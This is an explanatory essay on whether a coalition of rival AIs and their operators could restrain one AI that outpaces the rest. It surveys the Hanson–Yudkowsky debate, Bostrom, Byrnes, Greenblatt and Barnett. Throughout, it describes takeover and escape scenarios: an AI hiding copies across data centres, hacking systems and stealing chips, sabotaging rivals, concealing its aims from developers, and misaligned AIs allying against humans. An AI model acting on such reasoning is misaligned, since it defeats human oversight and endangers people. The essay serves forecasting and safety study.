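# Could rival AIs together stop one that had become far more intelligent than humans?

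## The dispute and the terms it uses

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a group of AIs could restrain one that had become much more capable than the rest. In a simple example, five companies each run an AI that does about as well as a skilled human at most intellectual work. Then one AI starts to improve much faster than the other four. Soon it does research that its own developers can't follow, and it stops doing what they ask. What would have to be true for the other four AIs, together with the people who run them, to stop it?

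Some writers think the leader would become so capable so quickly that the other four couldn't stop it even together. Others expect the four to contain it, much as the great powers of the nineteenth century kept one another in check. A less comfortable possibility is that the four would be strong enough but wouldn't try, because an AI with aims of its own might gain more from a deal with the leader than from helping humans stop it.

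### The vocabulary

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the five AIs match a good engineer in January and outclass every engineering firm in the world by December, that year is the takeoff. Much of this argument has taken place on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose entry *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff is much quicker.

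A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A system that beat the best physicists, lawyers and generals at their own jobs would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). He also gave reasons to expect one: an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and a machine mind can be copied together with everything it has learned.

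A takeoff is *local* when one AI or project improves so fast that it leaves all others behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky nicknamed this "foom". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicts an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and expects the jump to take weeks or hours. If all five AIs improved together, the takeoff might be just as fast, but not local.

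*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a stricter definition, under which an agent has the advantage only if it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Under both definitions, whether an agent has the advantage depends on its opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. By the same reasoning, the leader in the five-AI case should be compared with the other four AIs, since comparing it with unaided humans reveals little about whether it has the advantage.

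A *coalition* is several AIs, with or without the people who run them, acting jointly to restrain another AI. For example, the four trailing companies might pool their computing power and set their AIs to finding and shutting down the leader's copies. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares military powers using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about nine times in ten. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, while the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. These rough estimates illustrate how a power can crush a neighbor and still be weaker than everyone else combined.

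*Escape*, finally, means that the leading AI reaches a position where the coalition can no longer restrain it. It can do this without dominating the world. If it had hidden copies of itself in data centers on every continent and the coalition could not find them all, it would have escaped, even if it couldn't give orders to anybody.

### Far above humans, barely ahead of the rivals

Two quantities are easy to confuse. The *gap over humans* is how far an AI's abilities exceed those of the best humans, or of humanity working together. The *lead over rivals* is how far one AI is ahead of the next most capable AIs.

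In the earlier example of five AIs, suppose the takeoff has been running for some time and each of the four trailing AIs can now do in a day the research that would take a good human team a year. The leader can do it in twenty hours. It is more than four hundred times as fast as the human team, but only about 1.2 times as fast as each of its four rivals. Humans on their own would have no hope of keeping up with it, but the other four AIs might.

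Many arguments for a superintelligence concern only the first quantity. The advantages that Bostrom listed, speed and copying, belong to all five AIs if they run on similar chips. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) sets aside the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code over biological brains because every competing AI team has them. To argue for a large lead, one has to point to an advantage that only one AI has and the others can't quickly get, such as a secret discovery or a far bigger stock of computers.

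One AI can gain a large lead over the others only if there is plenty of room above human ability, although that room alone doesn't create the lead. If the best humans were already close to the limit of what anyone could do at a task, all five AIs would be close together under that limit.

The speed of takeoff, or how fast AIs are improving, determines how large a lead in ability results from a given lead in time. If ability doubles every year, a leader is about 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about eight thousand times. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader's guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, summarizes his argument that a project that starts only just behind may still be far inferior when the first one reaches superintelligence. These figures assume that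 the rival stays three months behind. If it can copy the leader's methods within a week, the leader is never more than twice as capable, even with weekly doublings.

It is also unclear what counts as one AI. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI might together outdo all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies. Most technologies spread this way. The five-AI case assumes that all copies of each AI work toward the same goals, which is a substantial assumption when the same model is working for thousands of customers with opposed interests.

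### What containment requires

For the coalition to succeed, four things have to hold.

1. **The rivals notice in time.** Somebody outside the leading project has to see that its AI is pulling away while there is still something to do about it. Grace reports two of Bostrom's reasons for doubt. Outsiders would have trouble tracing a small project that had been secret from the start, and the authorities might miss even a visible one if firms and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous.
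2. **They want to act.** The companies have to accept the cost and danger of a confrontation, and their AIs have to be willing to take part. An AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims may not be.
3. **They can act together.** Competitors have to share information they would normally guard, agree on who does what, and trust one another not to drop out.
4. **Their joint strength is enough.** What the coalition can bring to bear has to outweigh what the leader can.

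Parts of this list go back to the start of the dispute. In their collected exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson lists factors that decide how far one competitor can outdo the others, and Yudkowsky adds more. One is trust-busting, in which the competitors as a group, or some outside force, try to cap anyone's power. He notes that its success depends on how well they can monitor competitors and how well and quickly they can enforce the cap. Another is binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. Yudkowsky says other people tend to focus on these factors, while most of his own attention went to how an AI's improvements feed further improvements.

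The word "enough" in the last condition could mean enough to resist the leader or enough to restrain it. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rivals have an easier job than the leader because they need only be able to counter an attempt at domination, not to dominate. His example is the atomic bomb, which did not give the United States control of the world even though it had the bomb first. That seems right as far as it goes, but when the Soviet Union got its own bomb four years later, it could deter the United States but not disarm it. Four AIs that can keep the leader from ruling them have not necessarily restrained it, and the difference could matter a great deal for humans, who are less able to defend themselves.

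The conditions also affect one another. If four rivals each have a strength of 1, and strengths simply add up (a crude assumption), any three can stop a leader with a strength of 2, so the fourth can stay out. Stopping a leader with a strength of 3.5 takes all four, so a side deal with just one rival leaves the coalition too weak. If the leader instead starts level with each rival and doubles its relative strength every month, it equals all four combined after two months. A warning that arrives in the third month is then too late, however willing the rivals are.

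The three views dispute different items on the list. Those who expect the AI to escape mainly deny that the rivals' joint strength would be enough. Many also doubt that the rivals would notice in time, since a takeoff might last only a few weeks. People who hold this view can grant that the rivals would be willing and well organized, because they think this would not change the outcome.

Those who expect containment have to hold that all four conditions are met, at least by enough rivals to win. They argue mostly about strength, claiming that innovations spread and leads stay small, so the rest of the world outweighs any one project. They say less about willingness. Kokotajlo, who goes on to criticize the position, paraphrases it as saying that coalitions "will act to counterbalance" the frontrunner, as if they would do so simply because they could.

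Those who expect a bargain can grant that the rivals would notice, could work together and would be strong enough, and still predict that they would not use that strength on behalf of humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a world with many AIs of similar ability, in which no company has a significant lead. "Misaligned" here means that an AI's aims differ from the ones its makers intended. The essay argues that such AIs could side with one another against humans, even though containment looks most promising in this world. If so, showing that the lead over rivals will be small does not settle whether the rivals will help.

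### Where the dispute comes from

The argument began on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. On 12 November 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements secret until it can more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then asked the same about a small team of AIs, or a single AI, that improves itself.

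According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, both men expected machine intelligence to change the world quickly and make the economy grow far faster than it does now. Hanson expected the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to advance suddenly and leave the rest behind. In the terms used above, they agreed that the gap over humans would be large but disagreed about the lead over rivals.

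Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

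Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a much wider audience and introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the winner would gain. Bostrom thought a single project would probably gain such an advantage if takeoff was fast. Grace's guide to the chapter included a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who addressed coalitions directly. He wrote that even in wartime, alliances tend to spread a technology until at most a handful of factions are competing. Kokotajlo disagreed in 2019. He accepted Christiano's fairly gradual takeoff for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated the speed of takeoff again. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that speed matters because in a slow takeoff, ordinary political and economic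 competition among many parties determines the result, with no single party in control.

The rival AIs that were hypothetical in 2008 are products in 2026, and they rank close together. OpenAI and Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, for most of the year. Google took first place in late October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, and Anthropic regained it within weeks, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The story's starting point, with five AIs, is therefore fairly close to the industry's real position. But no takeoff had run its course when these companies held their leads, and Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments don't require the winner to start far ahead.

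## The view that one AI could outgrow all its rivals

People who hold this view think that in the five-AI case, one AI gets so far ahead that the other four can't stop it, even if they all want to. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have each defended a version. Their reasons differ, but all three versions roughly fit this argument:

1. An AI can become far more capable than the best humans.
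2. At some point, one AI's ability starts to rise very fast, over days or months instead of decades.
3. The rise begins in one project before it begins in any other.
4. Rivals can't copy the project's methods, or find their own, before the rise is over.
5. By then the lead is big enough to outweigh all the rivals together.
6. So the AI can escape.

Hanson also accepted the first premise, that an AI could become far more intelligent than humans, and some AI has to be first. Most of the disagreement is about how fast that AI would improve and whether rivals could copy its advances. The two questions are linked, because a rival would have little chance of copying anything in a week but a good chance in ten years. The premise about copying looks like the weakest one in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions. Byrnes has to make a much bolder claim about speed. All three say less about whether the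 lead would outweigh a whole coalition of rivals.

### Gains that speed up further gains

In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined foom as "a fast, local increase in capability". His main reason for expecting it to be fast is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves the process that makes it smarter. Humans first build an AI that can do some useful AI research. It finds an improvement to its own design, which makes it a slightly better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner. Human scientists also build on earlier work, but with much the same brains as their ancestors.

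In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares an AI improving itself to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a $100 bond pays 10% a year and the owner spends the interest, it pays out $500 over fifty years. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, the $100 grows to almost $12,000. In his notation, a constant investment returns y = mt, while reinvested returns follow dy/dt = my, so y grows as e^(mt).

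Yudkowsky expects an AI's loop to either die out or explode rather than follow such a smooth curve. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. If each one is instead 1.5 times as large as the last, the twentieth is more than two thousand times as large as the first. For a takeoff slow enough for humans to follow, returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he considers unlikely.

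One reader objected that m can take any value. Compounding at 2% a year has the same form as compounding at 2% an hour, so the equation alone can't rule out a slow takeoff. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule one out when he admitted he couldn't predict the numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans would experience as gradual are a tiny part of the possible range, much as livable temperatures are rare in the universe. His reply is only partly convincing, because the starting speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. Humans do the early work, and for a while the AI would still rely on them to build its hardware.

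Yudkowsky also expects sudden jumps. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. Then it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He suggests that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast, but that would still cut fifty years to five. Each later improvement would also run on the larger system. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can be enough to start a chain reaction. He expects another jump when the AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

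The argument so far doesn't favor any one AI, since all five could feed their gains back into research. Yudkowsky relied on differences in design to explain why one would pull ahead. The AI programs of 2008 had so little in common that an improvement to one was usually no use to another. He thought an AI would find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI with different code. Even two AIs with the same design would have trouble sharing knowledge. If each learned about apples separately, neither could interpret what the other had stored. An AI's improvements, and any further gains they led to, would therefore stay with that AI. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in most technologies, and sharing to become easier.

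A company can also keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo relies on this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), where he revisits his 2019 argument. He points out that in a soft takeoff, a corporation would only have to hoard its ideas for a few years, or even months. It could also lobby for rules that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. But spies, leaks and departing employees would shorten the lead, and a company that refuses to sell its innovations gives up money it may need to stay ahead.

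### A takeoff shorter than the usual lag

Bostrom's argument depends less on how an AI improves itself than on how long the takeoff lasts. He treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the AI is to improve. If the effort doubles but each gain becomes four times as hard, the AI improves half as fast.

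Bostrom expects the effort put into improving AI to grow. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's guide to an earlier chapter of his book, an AI that reached human level would attract more investment, and its owners could buy far more hardware for it. The AI itself would later supply much of the effort, a stage Bostrom calls the crossover. He also thinks the AI is likely to become easier to improve, and concludes that a slow takeoff is less likely than a fast or moderate one.

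Bostrom then compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between a leading project and its followers. According to Grace, he estimates from historical examples that this lag is a few months to a few years. If it is six months, a fast takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, would end long before the next project's began. Bostrom thinks it almost certain that only one project would be taking off at a time, and that project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

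A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so trailing a rival by six months hardly matters. Several projects would advance together, and Bostrom thinks none would ever be far enough ahead to overpower the others. The Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord likewise expect slow takeoffs to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years and could produce one winner or several. If it takes two years, a project six months behind the leader starts its own takeoff when the leader is a quarter of the way through. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects growth after the crossover to be exponential, which he thinks raises the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

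*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because each matters only if the takeoff, or some important part of it, is already fast. The objection has some merit. The crossover, for example, speeds up progress only if the AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

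The comparison with the usual lag is also flawed, because the historical lags come from technologies that leaders and followers both developed at human speed. If AI makes everyone's research a hundred times as fast, a follower could make up six months of work in about two days. A month-long takeoff would then last much longer than the lag. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the leader speeds up much more than its followers.

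Even then, Bostrom compares the leading project with the next one, not with a coalition. In his reply to the chapter, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it, partly because it might not share human caution. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline, but an AI might accept.

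### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions during their debate. Some are now easy to check, and Yudkowsky did better on two of them. He expected nothing from Cyc, a project to make a computer intelligent by entering millions of facts by hand, while Hanson thought it promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before anyone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Hanson thought running a scanned brain was slightly more likely to come first. But neither prediction has much to do with whether one AI would become far more capable than the others.

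Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the role of computing power, which matters more here. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He expected most of the progress to come from better algorithms. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when falling hardware costs let researchers use old methods on a larger scale, which is close to what happened. The current boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose creators used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

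Yudkowsky has since attributed this to the researchers' limits, saying they couldn't find a more efficient method. He may be right that such a method exists, but anyone who relied on his 2008 estimates would have been very surprised by what followed.

An AI built by a small secret project would find it hard to overtake the world before anyone noticed, because it would first have to buy, rent or steal a great many chips. But a company that already owns most of the chips has an advantage that its rivals can't copy by reading a paper, so the need for so much hardware doesn't necessarily make a single winner less likely.

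Hanson was also closer to right about sharing. The leading AIs now use variants of one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Developers routinely adapt one another's models or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Yudkowsky was partly right, because there is still no simple way to combine what two language models have learned separately. Averaging their internal numbers, for instance, generally works only if both started from the same partly trained model. But a rival that wants to catch up mostly needs the leader's methods, which have spread readily among developers.

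The evidence is mixed on how much an AI needs to learn from humans. Yudkowsky thought a good design could do without most accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero seemed to support this view in 2017, when it taught itself to play go better than any human without studying human games. But language models, which have turned out to be far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

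### Byrnes's brain in a box

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the recent record is a poor guide because it concerns the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, with a fairly simple core that a small group could discover. His main evidence is that people invented everything from farming to rockets using brains with one basic design.

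He guesses that a machine with human ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. That would be less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train LLMs in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten high-end chips, which are still cheap and almost impossible to track. This is why his title borrows the old phrase "brain in a box in a basement".

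Byrnes's boldest estimate is that getting from an AI that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, or at most ten people working for three years. By his account, the same step involves millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Byrnes expects the step to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would begin with nothing impressive and end with a superintelligence.

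He thinks so little work would remain because the hard part comes earlier. LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks imitation can't take them far beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, did in board games. Getting it to do anything LLMs can't would be very difficult. But once it could reach human level on its own, he thinks a little more research and training would take it well past that.

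Self-improvement hardly matters in this version. Byrnes agrees that a superintelligence could improve itself further, but he thinks the important jump would already have happened. In Bostrom's terms, an enormous effort overcomes high recalcitrance in *AI 2027*, while Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low enough that a small effort would do.

Rivals would then have LLMs, while the leader would have the equivalent of a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Christiano suggested that well-behaved AIs could protect the world by using up opportunities before a hostile AI could, for instance by securing vulnerable computers. Byrnes doubts this would work, because a much smarter AI would find opportunities that weaker ones had missed. He thinks a superintelligence could still crush or outbid mediocre AIs of the new kind even if they had been around for five years.

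If a superintelligence needs so little hardware, many people can build one, which counts against the idea of a single winner. Byrnes himself expects that tens of thousands of groups could build one once the method was known. He answers that the first AI would use its head start to steal chips, each of which would help it steal more, and that it could sabotage its competitors. He suggests that it could hack into nearly every computer system in the world within days or weeks. If he overestimates how much it could do in that time, it would soon have a great many rivals, because they would need so little hardware.

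### Objections to Byrnes's version

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes that worse versions of the new AI would come first, running on large clusters of chips and perhaps combined with LLMs. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more hardware will have an AI that does much of the work of AI research. If so, the basement project would face rivals that already had similar AI.

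Greenblatt also questioned the example of AlphaZero. He estimated that going from the level of a skilled human go player to far above the best one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Although that increase isn't huge, a project with ten chips couldn't easily get the three thousand it would need at the upper end of his estimate.

He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built a powerful AI. He assumed that the other groups weren't holding back on purpose. Byrnes predicts a much broader event, which could take two years. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research. He also counted the massive investment in AI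 as evidence for a slower takeoff, though only by about two to one.

In his reply, Byrnes compared LLMs to the go programs that existed before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. He also doubted that mixing in imitation would help, because a student who automatically repeated whatever she heard, instead of asking what it meant, would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that the go comparison instead suggests that LLMs would first automate a good deal of human work, and that the new AI would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing power. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, since AlphaGo came from Google DeepMind, a well-funded lab.

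Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on something like twenty separate innovations, each of which must have been useful by itself because evolution works in small steps. Researchers might find a few of them, build a weak general AI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that weak versions could well exist, but that nobody would be impressed by them until they did something LLMs couldn't, and by then the work would be nearly done.

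This reply protects his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, but it weakens the case that a new kind of AI could outgrow its rivals. As LLMs improve, such an AI has to do more before anyone finds it impressive, and it also faces stronger rivals when it arrives.

LLMs have become a lot stronger since Byrnes wrote. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools and search engines. If they can instead help discover the next kind of AI, several companies with strong LLMs might discover it at around the same time.

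Another objection, from one commenter, was that even a superintelligence would depend on human supply chains for a year or more, and would lose its power supply if civilization collapsed. Byrnes thought a single AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could survive by scavenging chips and slowly rebuild industry. The commenter accepted that this was possible without the electric grid, but expected it to be slow and painful. Slow rebuilding may be enough for an AI that has already won, but it doesn't help much against rivals that still have factories.

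### What MIRI's writers say now

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Its writers still expect a catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence soon, and still tend to describe AI's rise as very fast. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected to their claim that AI vastly outperforms humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all, pointing out that this hadn't been true of chess, writing or programming. A MIRI researcher agreed that the wording was exaggerated, and proposed saying that humans usually can't compete for more than a handful of years after AIs catch up with professionals.

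The same researcher wondered whether the conclusion would change if people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before superintelligence arrived. Shlegeris thought this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The world would already be full of capable AIs when the first superintelligence appeared, and he thought an argument for doom had to account for them.

Yudkowsky thought the extra time would help less. He compared AI development to raising a dragon in a city. The owners can practice while it is small, but once it is strong enough to burn the city down, whatever they have learned has to work the first time. He said this would be just as true if the dragon took ten years to grow, or if there were a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at slightly different speeds.

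So for Yudkowsky, the danger to humans doesn't depend on there being only one AI. But a hundred AIs of about equal ability would be very different from foom. Each would be far more capable than humans, and none would have much of a lead over the rest, so some might be able to stop the others from harming people.

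## The view that rivals together could hold it back

People who hold this view expect the four trailing AIs in the five-AI case to be more powerful together than the leader, at least with the help of everyone who uses them. Most people with this view accept that AIs will become far more capable than humans, but they doubt that one AI could get so far ahead that it could ignore the others.

No single writer has made the whole case. Hanson has done the most, and several others have added premises that his argument lacks.

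### Hanson on where progress comes from

Hanson's main premise is that leads stay small because progress comes from very many contributors. In a 2014 post about Bostrom's book, he defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. A brain does these tasks with specialized parts refined by evolution, and a computer does them with modules that programmers have written over decades. Hanson guessed that a broadly capable AI would need thousands of good modules. To take over the world, one project would have to improve them faster than everyone else combined. He thought this was far too much innovation even for a project as big as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

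He compared the idea of foom to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000, after hearing that a powerful thing called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. This person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and then making the whole town obey him. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places to run it.

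Hanson accepts that better software can help people write better software. But if the software helps outsiders almost as much as it helps the project that wrote it, the project gains little advantage over them. Keeping the software secret would cost the project income that it needs to grow.

A project that does 1% of the world's AI research would have to become 99 times as productive to match everyone else's combined output, even if nobody else sped up. But if five companies each do about a fifth of the research, the leader only has to become about four times as productive. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against the small team he had in mind than against one of today's big AI companies.

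Hanson also relies on history. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, expects it to double every few months after a transition of roughly a decade. He thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He also says that when humans, farming and industry first appeared, large parts of the world sped up together. One reader replied that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa, and industry began among a few million people in Britain. The reader has a point, since the other human species of the time died out instead of speeding up along with ours. Britain's neighbors did much better because they could copy its machines.

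### Why rivals would bother

Containment also depends on rivals being willing to act, which Hanson partly addresses. He argues that large firms and governments can already do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control without understanding how they work inside. A company that harms others may face lawsuits, lose customers and turn politicians against it. Hanson sees no reason why the same pressures shouldn't work on organizations that run on AI.

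In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson adds that fear of punishment does more than kindness to stop people from seizing one another's property. Anyone who joins a successful grab also has to worry about being the next target. The AIs in second and third place would worry about this with a leader that had just robbed everyone else. Still, Hanson admits that any group, including a group of AIs, might try a grab if it thought it had enough force at the time.

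These pressures work only while the rest of the world is stronger than the offender. Hanson acknowledged in 2017 that law, competition and politics might fail against an AI that had outgrown everyone else. So his answer about willingness depends on his claim that leads stay small.

### The assumptions behind a local takeoff

Hanson thinks foom requires many unlikely things to happen together. In a podcast debate, he listed seven:

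1. A weak AI quickly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor it and stop it.
3. It improves at a broad range of tasks.
4. It has goals and plans of its own, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its makers or any other humans.
6. Its values have changed from those its makers gave it.
7. None of the other AIs notices its grab for power and opposes it.

He had put the chance of foom at "much less than one percent" in the Quillette essay. There he stressed that the breakthrough would have to be a big jump, improve many kinds of abilities, and stay secret within one project for a long time, each of which he considers rare. In *AI risk, again*, he argued that an AI this large would have enormous trouble coordinating its own parts.

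If the seven assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all seven would be 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Hanson's opponent in the debate objected that almost any prediction looks unlikely when split into enough parts, and that he could just as easily list everything that has to go right for the world to avoid foom. Hanson replied that his opponent would then have to name some underlying event that would make all seven happen together.

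The first assumption might be that an AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude in a short time. If that happened, people would have more trouble monitoring it, and other AIs would have more trouble opposing it. If the first assumption has a 50% chance, and each of the other six has a 90% chance once the ones before it are true, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Multiplying the probabilities settles very little until people agree on how likely the first assumption is.

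Some of the other assumptions also look less unusual than they once did. Language models got better at programming, law and mathematics together as companies trained larger ones, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of thousands of separate modules. Companies now build AIs that pursue goals over long tasks, because customers want them. Hanson's assumption about secrecy has held up better, since AI developers have quickly adopted one another's methods. This assumption matters most for the containment view, because a broad and sudden advance doesn't give anyone a large lead if five companies have it within a few months.

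*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 post, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need the rest of the economy because it could build a better one from scratch, and that it would find internal coordination easy. Hanson responded in the comments that an AI becomes that capable only after it has pulled ahead, so its later abilities can't explain why its owners failed to notice and stop it earlier.

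That's a good reply, but it doesn't show that the owners would notice. Another commenter pointed out that developers had no reliable way to measure which abilities were dangerous, and no mechanism to halt training when a model reached them. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would quickly look into anything that drove customers away. But an AI hiding its aims would have good reason to keep customers happy until it was ready to act.

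In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson concluded from this that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

### How unequal power usually gets

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, adds a premise about how power is usually distributed. In an outline he posted for comment, he suggested looking at the wealth of individuals, the power of nations and the revenue of companies. These roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have most of the total, but a single holder rarely has more than 80%. Barnett concludes that, without strong evidence to the contrary, people should consider it unlikely that one AI could easily take over the world.

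But an AI could escape with much less than 80%. If strengths simply add up, an AI with 51% of the total is stronger than all its rivals together. One with 40% matches its opponents if a third of the remaining strength stays out of the fight. Shares like these have been more common in history than shares above 80%.

The result also depends on what is being measured. Nobody owns 80% of the world's wealth, but Google has for many years handled about 90% of web searches. Barnett's comparison supports the idea of containment only if power among AIs is distributed more like wealth than like web searches.

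One reader asked why Barnett had left out biological species. Humans have far more power than every other large animal, and no group of other species keeps them in check. In Hanson's podcast debate, his opponent similarly pointed out that other species usually push back when one spreads beyond its niche, but that this had stopped working against humans. Hanson answered that other animals were very bad at monitoring threats and coordinating, with no councils to watch for attacks and no authority to report them to.

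The species comparison suits the gap between AIs and humans better than the gap between a leading AI and its rivals. If AIs become far more capable than people, humans on their own could end up in the position other animals are in now. But other animals couldn't study human methods and adopt them, whereas an AI company can hire a competitor's engineers or work out how its product was made. A rival AI would be as helpless as other animals are against humans only if it couldn't copy what had put the leader ahead.

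Barnett also argues that an AI might not attack even if it could win. War destroys resources and the attacker might lose, so two rational parties can usually both do better by trading or compromising. People sometimes reply that a very powerful AI would beat humans easily. Barnett responds that this would also reduce the AI's reason to attack, because humans that weak would pose no threat and the AI would gain little by defeating them.

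His readers found several gaps in this. Even weak humans could threaten an AI indirectly, by building another one with different goals. The damage from a war might also seem tiny to an AI that hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system, even if it had to spend fifty years rebuilding. Another reader suggested that misaligned AIs might expect any advantage over humans to be temporary, and so decide to use it quickly.

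This last point is a problem for the containment view if it also applies to rival AIs. Rivals that are catching up will soon be able to restrain the leader, but that gives the leader a reason to strike first. Before 1914, Germany's leaders made a similar calculation about Russia's growing army.

Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be considerably higher in the very long run. One reader asked whether he meant fifty calendar years or the amount of change people would now expect in fifty years. If AI speeds up research tenfold, that much change could happen in five years.

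### Barak on relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs and is believed to have chemical and biological weapons. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger.

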